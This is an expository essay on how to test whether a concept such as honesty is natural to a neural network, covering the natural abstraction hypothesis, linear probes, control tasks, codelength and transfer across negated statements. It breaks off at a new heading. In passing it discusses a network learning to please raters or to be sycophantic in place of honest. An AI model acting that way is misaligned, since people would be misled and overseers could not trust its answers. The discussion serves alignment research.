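# Operational tests for whether a concept is natural to a neural network

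## What it would mean for a concept to be natural to a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly changing them in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on a body of data. The designers choose the data and the measure of error, but they do not choose the concepts that the network forms during training, and often do not know what those concepts are.

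People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, often hope that some of these concepts will turn out to be the ones they need. Honesty, for example, is hard to define, but a trainer can collect honest and dishonest answers, reward the honest ones, and hope that the network learns the concept. The hope is reasonable if the network already has something like a concept of honesty from learning to predict text, and if training reinforces that concept rather than another. Alignment researchers would then call the concept natural to the network. But other concepts fit the same examples. An answer that tells people what they already believe will usually look honest to the people who grade it, so a network that learned to give such answers would pass its training without learning to be honest.

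The target concept is the one the trainer wants the network's behaviour to depend on. A rival concept is a different one that gives the same labels as the target on most or all of the training examples. To call a target natural is to predict that the network's behaviour will come to depend on it rather than on a rival, and this prediction is at least partly testable.

### Training, activations and directions

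Most of the networks at issue are language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Pretraining uses a huge and varied collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a chosen set of data, and trainers use this stage to try to instil honesty or obedience. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the fine-tuning data as often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining data, and usually narrower in topic. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model whose developers fine-tuned it on worked examples, then on preferences between answers, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the model's pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens and all its post-training together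 about 45 billion, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. Such a ratio might suggest that fine-tuning mostly selects among concepts that pretraining has already formed.

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new one. The list a layer outputs for a given input is called an activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, often several thousand. A direction is a unit vector in that space. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how far the activation lies along that direction. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 along the direction (0.8, −0.6). If the score along some direction is high whenever the input text is about dogs and low otherwise, that direction is a candidate for the network's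 concept of a dog.

We look at directions rather than single entries of the list because single entries, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated concepts. The idea that directions represent concepts better is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, distinguishes a strong version, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which they are the best representation of some. It finds support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. It also defines a concept broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. The breadth matters here because the rival concept a network learns may not have a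 name.

The seed is the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights and the order of its data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with only the seeds varied within a size. Comparing such runs helps separate the effects of a network's data from the effects of chance.

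### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The main theoretical reason to expect networks to share our concepts comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits the idea into three claims.

The first is that the physical world allows compact summaries. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is the only number needed to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a box of gas, chaotic collisions wipe out nearly all information about where each molecule was, leaving a few stable quantities such as the total energy and the volume. Wentworth claims that, in general, only a small fraction of the information about a system is relevant far away from it.

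Second, these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. We have words for trees and cars but not for arbitrary collections of atoms.

The third claim is that learners of many different designs converge on approximately the same summaries. A trainer needs this claim most because it covers neural networks. Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about the third, though he expects to need experiments to find out which theorems to prove.

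The argument for convergence is roughly that no learner can track everything, so each must discard most of what it could observe, and what is worth keeping depends on what the learner has to predict. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), an exposition and critique of Wentworth's programme, illustrates this with a cat chasing a mouse. The movements of single hairs on the cat have no effect that the mouse could predict, so the mouse can ignore them. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, as would almost anything else that interacted with the cat.

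Chan and his co-authors also point out an assumption that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, which they must be to be of much use. A learner could track a gear's speed and its temperature, but it could also track a weighted sum of the two, with any weights. If learners used such mixtures, there would be infinitely many concepts arbitrarily close to the one we meant, and no modest set of examples could single it out. Wentworth claims that learners mostly don't use them. A person who has never seen snow learns the concept after a few sightings, which would be surprising if there were thousands of nearly identical concepts to choose from.

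*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a weaker view, that convergence is real but depends on the learners having similar data, designs and tasks, and can fail when those change. It compares shared concepts to the shared body shape of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. The main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about which ordinary photographs show apples but can be made to label an apple a toaster by a change to the pixels that a person can barely see. A network's concept of goodness might similarly be close to ours on familiar cases but far from ours once someone optimizes hard for it. Most of the evidence that networks converge fits both views equally well, so a trainer who finds such evidence should not assume the stronger one.

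### Alignment by default

Wentworth had already applied the idea to alignment in *Alignment By Default* (2020), where he asked whether ordinary training methods alone might produce an aligned AI. He concluded that they might, with a probability of about 10%. His argument has two steps, and a test for naturalness is worth having because of the gap between them.

The first step concerns a network that only learns to predict. A simulation that tracked every molecule in some people's bodies would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain their values. But nobody could point to the values in it, because the recipe for reading them off the model, which Wentworth calls the embedding, would be too complicated to use. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Real image networks, by contrast, have simple embeddings of trees, sometimes a single neuron or a direction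 across a few neurons. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction and a network with limited capacity has to rely on such summaries. He gives a chance of about 70% that a broad class of predictive learners will end up with a similarly simple embedding of human values.

In the second step, someone trains that network further on data about what people want. Any such data is a proxy. Ratings, for example, record what raters approved of, which is related to what is good for them but not the same. A learner rewarded for fitting the ratings more closely will model the rating process itself if it can. Wentworth hopes this won't happen. If the network already has a simple embedding of human values, using that embedding "as a proxy for our proxy," in his phrase, is an easy way to score well. If the data is also noisy enough, training may never lead the network to model the raters,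 even though that would score better.

So the data has to be good enough to suggest the concept, but too noisy to reveal the proxy. Wentworth concedes that there may be no data that meets both conditions. In an invented example of how they conflict, raters mark 1,000 statements true or false. The concept is whether a statement is true, and the proxy is whether it seems true to a rater. The two agree on 950 statements and differ on 50, which are popular misconceptions and truths that sound wrong. If the labels record the raters' judgements exactly, the proxy fits all 1,000 and the concept only 950, so accuracy favours the proxy.

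Now suppose that a software fault flips 45% of the labels at random. The rival should fit about 550 of them and the target about 545, while a concept unrelated to either would fit about 500, give or take 16. The labels still favor these two concepts over unrelated ones, but they no longer separate the two, because the expected gap of 5 is smaller than the chance variation in that gap, which is about 7. Which concept the network learns now depends on its pretraining, which is what Wentworth is counting on. If the fault flips half the labels, they carry no information about either concept. If the trainer keeps the 45% fault but collects 100,000 statements, the gap grows to about 500 and its chance variation only to about 70, so the labels again favor the rival by more than chance would explain.

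Only random error helps in this way. An error that raters make consistently, such as trusting a confident tone, is part of the rival, and more data makes it easier to learn. A trainer who could find the 50 awkward statements might leave them out. The remaining training data would be ambiguous, meaning that the target and the rival give the same answer on every example. Training would then neither reward nor penalize learning the rival instead of the target.

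Wentworth gives the second step a 10 to 20% chance of success if the first succeeds. Multiplying this by the first step's chance of success gives 7 to 14%, or about 10% overall. He thinks most training objectives are so poor that even a little data would distinguish them from human values, and that the path works, if at all, because people try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well. But this selects for systems that look right to the people choosing, which is the proxy problem again and the failure he most expects.

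One commenter on the post illustrates the optimistic case with an example. Someone who does not speak your language points at two power outlets. You assume they mean power outlets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, although the two examples fit both concepts equally well. A second commenter restates the argument in terms of learning theory, saying that a network needs fewer labels to learn a target that is short to describe using what it learned in pretraining. It still needs some labels, as the commenter notes, and those must bear the right relation to what people value.

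In replies to these comments, Wentworth clarified a point that he says almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed. He is fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values, such as the trees, cars and other people we care about, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident that "human values" is one, since values vary across cultures much more than the concept of a tree does. This seems to conflict with the wording of the post, which attaches the 70% to human values themselves. He replies that the argument requires only that values take little extra description in a system that has already learned many natural abstractions.

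The clarification makes the matter harder to settle by theory. Honesty and following instructions are neither physical objects like trees nor the whole of human values, so it is unclear from the hypothesis whether they are natural to a network, and finding out requires examining networks.

### Three questions in one word

Looking requires some care about what one is looking for, because "natural" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

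One question is whether the network represents the concept, meaning that we can recover it from the activations by some simple rule. The rule must be simple because, as the molecular forest shows, a complicated enough rule can recover almost anything from a rich enough model.

Another question is whether the network uses the concept. A network may carry information that plays no part in producing its output. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a probe's success as evidence of correlation, and call a structure a feature only if changing it also changes the network's behaviour.

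The last question is whether further training will settle on the concept when rivals are available. This is the question the trainer cares about, and the subject of Wentworth's second step. Answering yes to the other two is not enough, because the network may also represent and use a rival. Even with plain factual knowledge, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that language models can reliably recall some facts but fail to build on them when fine-tuned on something new.

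Researchers have five tests to hand, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that takes activations as its input, to predict whether the concept applies, and measure its accuracy on examples it was not trained on.
2. Apply the same probe to data of a different kind from its training examples.
3. Change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes accordingly.
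4. Look for the concept in networks with other seeds and other architectures.
5. Train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few items of a large learned dictionary, and see whether one of those items matches the concept.

Probing and the dictionary search help show whether the network represents the concept, and changing the activations helps show whether the network uses it. Checking for recurrence across networks helps test Wentworth's claim of convergence. None of the five tests trains the network further, so any evidence they give about the outcome of training is indirect.

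Rival concepts can also make test results misleading. Suppose a researcher has checked the facts behind the same 1,000 statements, so that the labels now follow the target, truth. A probe that detected plausibility perfectly, but not truth, would score 95%. A probe that detected truth and was right on 90% of statements of every kind would have lower overall accuracy, with 900 correct answers against 950. On the 50 statements where truth and plausibility differ, the first probe gets none right and the second about 45. The other 950 don't help to show which probe detects truth, and adding more like them wouldn't change that. A researcher who gathers statements without a particular rival in mind may well end up with fewer than 50 that distinguish the rival from the target, and possibly none.

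## Measure how easily a linear probe reads the concept

The first test uses a linear probe as the simple rule for recovering a concept from a network's activations. The probe is easy to fit, but it is harder to tell whether a good score is due to the network or only to the probe and the data.

### Fitting the probe

The researcher starts with examples labelled for the target concept, such as 1,000 statements, half of them true, then runs each through the network and records the activation at every layer. A language model computes a separate activation for each token, so the researcher must reduce these to one per statement at each layer. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses either the activation at the last token, which can draw on all the text before it, or the average over all tokens.

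Some entries of an activation vary far more than others. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, therefore subtract each entry's mean over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation. They then fit a logistic regression, which assigns an example with activation x the probability

P(concept applies) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one per entry, and b is a constant. A score w·x + b of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Converted back to the original units and scaled to length one, w is the direction that the probe proposes for the concept. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that minimize

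(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 if the concept applies to example i and −1 if it does not. The sum penalizes confident mistakes: a score of 2 costs 0.13 if the concept applies and 2.13 if it doesn't. The term with λ, known as L2 regularization, penalizes large weights.

Researchers should not use the examples that supply the final score to choose λ or the layer. Suppose none of a network's 32 layers carries the concept, and there are 200 test examples. Each probe's accuracy will typically differ from 50% by about 3.5 points by chance. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 57%. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem. The researcher splits the data into five parts, sets one aside, cross-validates within the other four to pick λ and the layer, refits on all four, and scores the result once on the part set aside. The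 researcher does this for each part and uses the average of the five scores as the estimate.

Related examples, such as paraphrases of one statement, should stay on the same side of every data split, or the probe can score well by recognizing them. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for information about a text's authorship, uses splits grouped this way to choose the probe's regularization penalty. It compares models two thirds of the way through each network instead of picking the best layer for each.

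Gao and colleagues used a simpler scheme, with one validation set and five random splits, on six language models and six datasets. Their probes averaged 86.6% accuracy at the layer chosen on validation data and 81.9% across all layers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes at the chosen layers reached 93.4% for sarcasm and 77.0% for hate speech. This gap doesn't establish that sarcasm is the more natural concept, because people may disagree more about which posts are hateful, and no probe can predict inconsistent labels.

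### Perfect separation is cheap

In a large network, some hyperplane (the many-dimensional counterpart of a line) nearly always separates the positive examples from the negative ones, whatever the labels. Checking only whether one exists would be quicker, but it would rarely distinguish a natural concept from an arbitrary set of labels.

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling p points in N dimensions a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the result, which amounts to

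C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (p−1 choose k) for k from 0 to N−1]

The formula assumes the points are in general position, meaning any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and C(4, 2) = 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of them are separable. When p is no larger than N, the sum includes every nonzero coefficient and the total is 2^p, so every labelling is separable.

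With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a language model's activations, all 2^1000 labellings of 1,000 points in general position are linearly separable. Requiring a particular score for each point gives 1,000 independent linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights, which always have a solution. A probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy for truth, but also for labels assigned by coin flip. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives that the share of separable labellings falls to one half only when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which here means 8,192 statements.

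Real activations may not be in general position, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when they aren't. Even then, training accuracy is seldom a useful measure of how easily a probe reads a concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts on an image classifier's activations, with 100 images per concept, and every training set was perfectly separable.

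If many hyperplanes fit the data, the data also don't fully determine the probe's direction. Gao and colleagues refitted their probes 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the examples each time, and measured how similar the resulting directions were on a scale where 1 means identical up to sign. The median similarity across their settings was 0.90 when they tuned λ and 0.81 when they fixed it in advance. This check is important for anyone who plans to use the direction as well as the probe's predictions.

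### Controls

Accuracy on unseen examples is much better evidence, since nothing in the activations predicts the next coin flip. But a probe can do well on them without reading the concept, so researchers use several controls to check for this.

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and check that the probe's accuracy falls to chance. When *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffled the labels for 1,000 image classes, test accuracy fell to between 0.02% and 0.20%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. This test is easy to pass. If the real labels mostly depend on which words are present, a probe can score well by memorizing the words, and its accuracy will still drop to chance after shuffling.

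Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a harder control for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "run" might be labeled a preposition everywhere it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, but a probe that identifies words and memorizes their tags will also succeed on new sentences. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from memorization. This comparison is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although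 the linear probe must also have memorized a lot to score 71.2% on 45 arbitrary tags.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that we can't tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real text, always gets the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, which is unlike any real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe was the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels, because a representation that encodes which word is present in effect encodes that word's label too.

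When a concept applies to whole statements, the researcher has to identify what a probe might be memorizing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and success. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the average margin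 was 0.263. One could similarly shuffle the labels of true and false statements within each topic.

Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network. Random weights still preserve much of the information in the input, and a probe may be able to use it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed the Pythia language models on number comparisons and found scores of 0.86 to 0.89 before training. A probe can do this by learning a value for each number from its token and subtracting one value from the other, so the comparison happens in the probe. For a network that designs drug molecules, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a probe score for drug-likeness of 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so these probes failed to detect a real effect of training. Other cases do show an effect of training. *The Signs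 Were Always There* (2026) searched the individual dimensions of Qwen 3.5-4B for meaningful features, and the search scored 0.80 on the trained model and 0.61 on a copy with random weights.

A probe can be compared with a classifier trained on the raw input, which doesn't use the network at all. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, include this comparison in their definition of a learned representation. By their definition, a network has learned a representation only if no equally simple function of the input yields the same thing. For text, the usual baseline is a logistic regression on word counts that gives more weight to rare words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both this baseline and the strategy of always guessing the more common label.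 In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which is about recognizing unsafe prompts, short sequences of characters made a stronger baseline than whole words.

How much a probe on activations improves on word counts depends on the concept. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 from word counts and 0.97 from a probe carried over from another model. One might expect this gap, since word counts can misread phrases such as "not bad". The gap is much smaller for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe on Gemma-3-12B-IT, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Such a small gap leaves open whether the model has the concept, because the labels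 can be predicted almost as well from the wording alone. The researcher then needs new examples in which sycophantic and candid answers use similar words.

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how many labels it needed. The number of labels matters for naturalness because fine-tuning data is limited and Wentworth's argument depends on the network learning the target from rather poor labels.

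Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the two in one measure. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability q, an ideal code uses −log₂ q bits for that label. That is 1 bit at 50%, 0.15 bits at 90% and 3.3 bits at 10%, so the message is shorter when the probe gives the correct labels higher probabilities.

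At the outset they have no probe. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. The total is the online codelength:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ qⱼ(yⱼ | xⱼ), with j running from t₁ + 1 to n

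where qⱼ is the probe trained on all the blocks before the one that contains example j. Here is an invented case with 800 statements, two possible labels and two concepts to compare:

| Labels sent | Bits for concept A | Bits for concept B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 |
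| Total | 210 | 350 |

By the last block, both probes need 0.1 bits per label, so their accuracies may well be identical. But concept A has a much shorter code because its probe learned most of the pattern from 100 labels, while concept B's probe learned almost nothing from that many. Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. Dividing 800 by the codelength gives a compression score of 3.8 for A and 2.3 for B. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this score to compare datasets of different sizes.

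On real data, codelength and accuracy can disagree. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. A neural-network probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, which wrongly suggests that the random tags were easier to read. The codelengths, 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, gave the correct ranking. Over ten versions of the probe, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight and codelength in none. Codelength also separated trained from random weights more clearly. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when random weights replaced everything above the word vectors, while the codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

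We can call a concept more extractable the less data, or the shorter the code, a learner needs to recover it from the activations. Codelength depends on the examples, the block sizes and the kind of probe, so a single figure means little without a comparison. One comparison is with the control task. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a selective probe should compress the real labels but do no better on the control labels than a code with no probe. For a trainer, it is more useful to compare the target concept with a rival on the same inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether fine-tuning will settle on the more extractable of the two.

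### Correlated concepts

None of these controls guards against a rival concept such as plausibility, which a trained network might compute using much more than word counts.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built probes that were bound to have this fault. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and tested 148 concepts, which were objects such as horses, dogs and cars. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They ran it on more images without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50, then trained a new probe with those 50 images as its positive examples. The new probe for horses was therefore trained without any images of horses. On unseen images, half of which contained the object, these false-positive probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

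The directions were also alike, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to share a room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that appear with the object, not from the object itself, and their visualizations for the car probe do seem to show roads and vegetation.

The numbers may overstate this because the false positives, by construction, scored high along the ordinary probe's direction. A probe trained to pick them out would tend to recover that direction even if it did encode the object. Still, a probe trained without any examples of its concept can evidently come within seven points of normal accuracy, so we can't determine from a probe's accuracy which concept it has found.

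Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested how correlation affects probe scores. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, then inserted the artifact into the images on which they ran their probes, mostly into melanomas. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the artifact. Yet as the correlation between artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artifact's share of the probe scores in the last two layers also rose, to as much as 12%.

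The researcher can break the correlation in the data by collecting equal numbers of plausible truths, implausible truths, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. On these statements, a perfect detector of plausibility scores 50% as a detector of truth, not 95% as in the earlier example. The researcher can also fit a probe for each concept to the same statements and compare the codelengths. Both methods only test rival concepts that someone has thought of.

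### Unused concepts and nonlinear ones

Critics of probes often point out that a network may carry information it never uses. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give an example from the language model Gemma-2-2B in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They removed features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the prediction of the next token. The average score fell from about 103 to 41, but the model's top choice of next token did not change on any prompt. When they did the same with a truthfulness probe, the top choice changed on a quarter of the prompts.

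The objection is right, but it matters less when probing is a first step. The next token is a narrow measure of behaviour, and a model can recognize an insult quoted in a harassment report without repeating it or commenting on it. Besides, the trainer hopes fine-tuning will make behaviour depend on a concept the network already represents, and a concept can be available for fine-tuning before the network uses it for anything.

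A linear probe may also miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. Suppose a concept applies when exactly one of two scores is positive. It then applies at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but not at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and no straight line puts more than three of these four points on the correct side. The network's later layers are nonlinear, so they could still read the concept easily. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) compared probes by a Bayesian criterion that rewards a good fit to the labels and penalizes unnecessary complexity. For the language model BERT, a nonlinear probe sometimes scored better. They conclude that it is a mistake to equate "linear" with "easy to extract".

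They are probably right, so it makes sense to try small nonlinear probes after a linear one has failed, with the same controls. Small probes need not memorize much. When Hewitt and Liang cut their neural-network probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10, its selectivity on parts of speech rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Codelength also helps, because a complicated probe that needs many labels to learn its rule will have a long code even if it ends up accurate.

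### What a pass and a fail license

A researcher may say that truth, or something correlated with it in these statements, is easy to read from the network if a probe for truth does well on unseen statements from the balanced set, clearly beats the word-count and untrained-network baselines, and has a much shorter code than the probe for control labels. This result justifies the next test, on a different kind of data, where many probes fail. If the probe for plausibility has an equally short code, the result gives no reason to expect that training will favor truth over plausibility.

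A poor score may not mean that the network lacks the concept, since the labels may be noisy or too few, or the researcher may have recorded activations at the wrong token. As a check, the researcher can use the same activations to fit a probe for something the network must represent, such as the topic of each statement. If that probe works, and neither more labels nor a small nonlinear probe improves the score for truth, then fine-tuning would probably have to build the concept rather than select it, and a trainer should not count on a small dataset to do that. If the truth probe scores well but a classifier on the raw text does just as well, the test is inconclusive and the researcher needs better examples.

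## Test the probe on kinds of data it was not trained on

A probe that passes the first test detects either truth or something that was correlated with truth in the statements the researcher collected. The second test applies the same probe, without refitting it, to a different kind of statement, where that correlation may not hold.

### Why new data is stronger evidence

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, assembled small datasets of simple true and false statements, most of them with a single template and topic. Some compare two numbers written as words, and another gives English meanings for Spanish words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran a text-only classifier on these statements as a baseline. It was 97 to 99% accurate on the number comparisons. When trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, it was only 49% accurate, while Marks and Tegmark's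 probes reached 97%. The probes had found something in the activations that worked for both kinds of statement, while what the classifier had learned about the wording of number comparisons did not help with translations.

A rival concept can explain a good score on both familiar and new data only if it agrees with the target on both. A good score on a new kind of data therefore rules out only the rivals that would have given different answers on it.

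Testing a probe on a new topic may rule out very few other explanations for its accuracy. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely the truth of a statement tracks the probability that a language model assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations. They also trained probes only to distinguish likely from unlikely text, with no factual statements in the training data, and these were accurate on the translations. Transfer from cities to translations therefore can't show whether a probe detects truth or likelihood. Negated statements are a better test because a model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. Where the correlation was negative, the likelihood probes tended to do worse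 than chance. Garg reports that truth probes trained on plain and negated city statements were 96 to 99% accurate on negated translations.

### Building the ladder

The researcher should therefore list the rivals first, then look for data on which each would give the wrong answer. The result is a series of datasets that keep the concept fixed while changing the topic, wording, negation, difficulty or type of task. The series should include even small changes of wording, since *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that truth probes are sensitive to paraphrases and typos.

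The researcher fits a probe at every layer on each rung, then applies it unchanged to all the other rungs at the same layer. This gives one grid of scores per layer, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. AUROC suits the grid better than accuracy because the cut-off between "true" and "false" often shifts between datasets, even when the probe still ranks true statements above false ones. The researcher also compares the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones.

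Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built a ladder of nine tasks, shown here with invented examples:

| Task | What it takes to check the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Lyon is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Lyon is not in Peru. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Lyon is in France and Osaka is in Japan. |
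| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Lyon, Nice. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Japan: Osaka, Lima, Kyoto, Oslo, Nice. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Japan and 1 in Peru: Osaka, Lima, Kyoto, Oslo, Nice, Cairo. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 21 + 34 = 55 |
| A2 | Two operations | (21 + 34) − 5 = 50 |
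| A3 | Three operations | (21 + 34) / (9 − 4) = 11 |

They ran it on four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and probed the activation at the last token. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

### Negation, layer by layer

Probes trained on F0 were nearly perfect on unseen F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements of F1, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on F0 transferred well to F1. A layer 7 probe tested only on F0 would therefore have scored very well despite having learned the wrong concept.

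The explanation that Poulis and colleagues test comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), who proposed that two directions carry information about truth. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version of their account, a statement's truth shifts its activation by

τ·g·t_G + τ·p·h·t_P

The direction t_G is polarity-invariant, meaning that true statements lie further along it than false ones whether or not they contain "not". The direction t_P is polarity-dependent, meaning that it ranks affirmative statements correctly and negated ones backwards. The numbers g and h give the size of each shift. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a concept they call close association would behave like t_P. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence denies that Paris is in France.

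If every training statement is affirmative, p is always +1, and the labels cannot separate the two directions. A probe that takes the difference between the average true activation and the average false one will point along g·t_G + h·t_P. If the two directions are orthogonal, the probe's average score on negated statements is higher for true ones than for false ones by an amount proportional to g² − h². The probe therefore transfers when g is larger than h, but scores false negated statements higher on average when h is larger than g.

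Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains, which in this simplified account is proportional to h² and g². At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% and the polarity-invariant one about 10%, so the probe should invert, and it did. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the polarity-invariant direction explained more, and the polarity-dependent one was fading. Bürger and co-authors had worked at layer 12 of a similar model, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-dimensional picture of Bürger and co-authors captures a transitional stage in the network's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, at right angles a few layers later, and finally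 the same.

### Statements that take work to check

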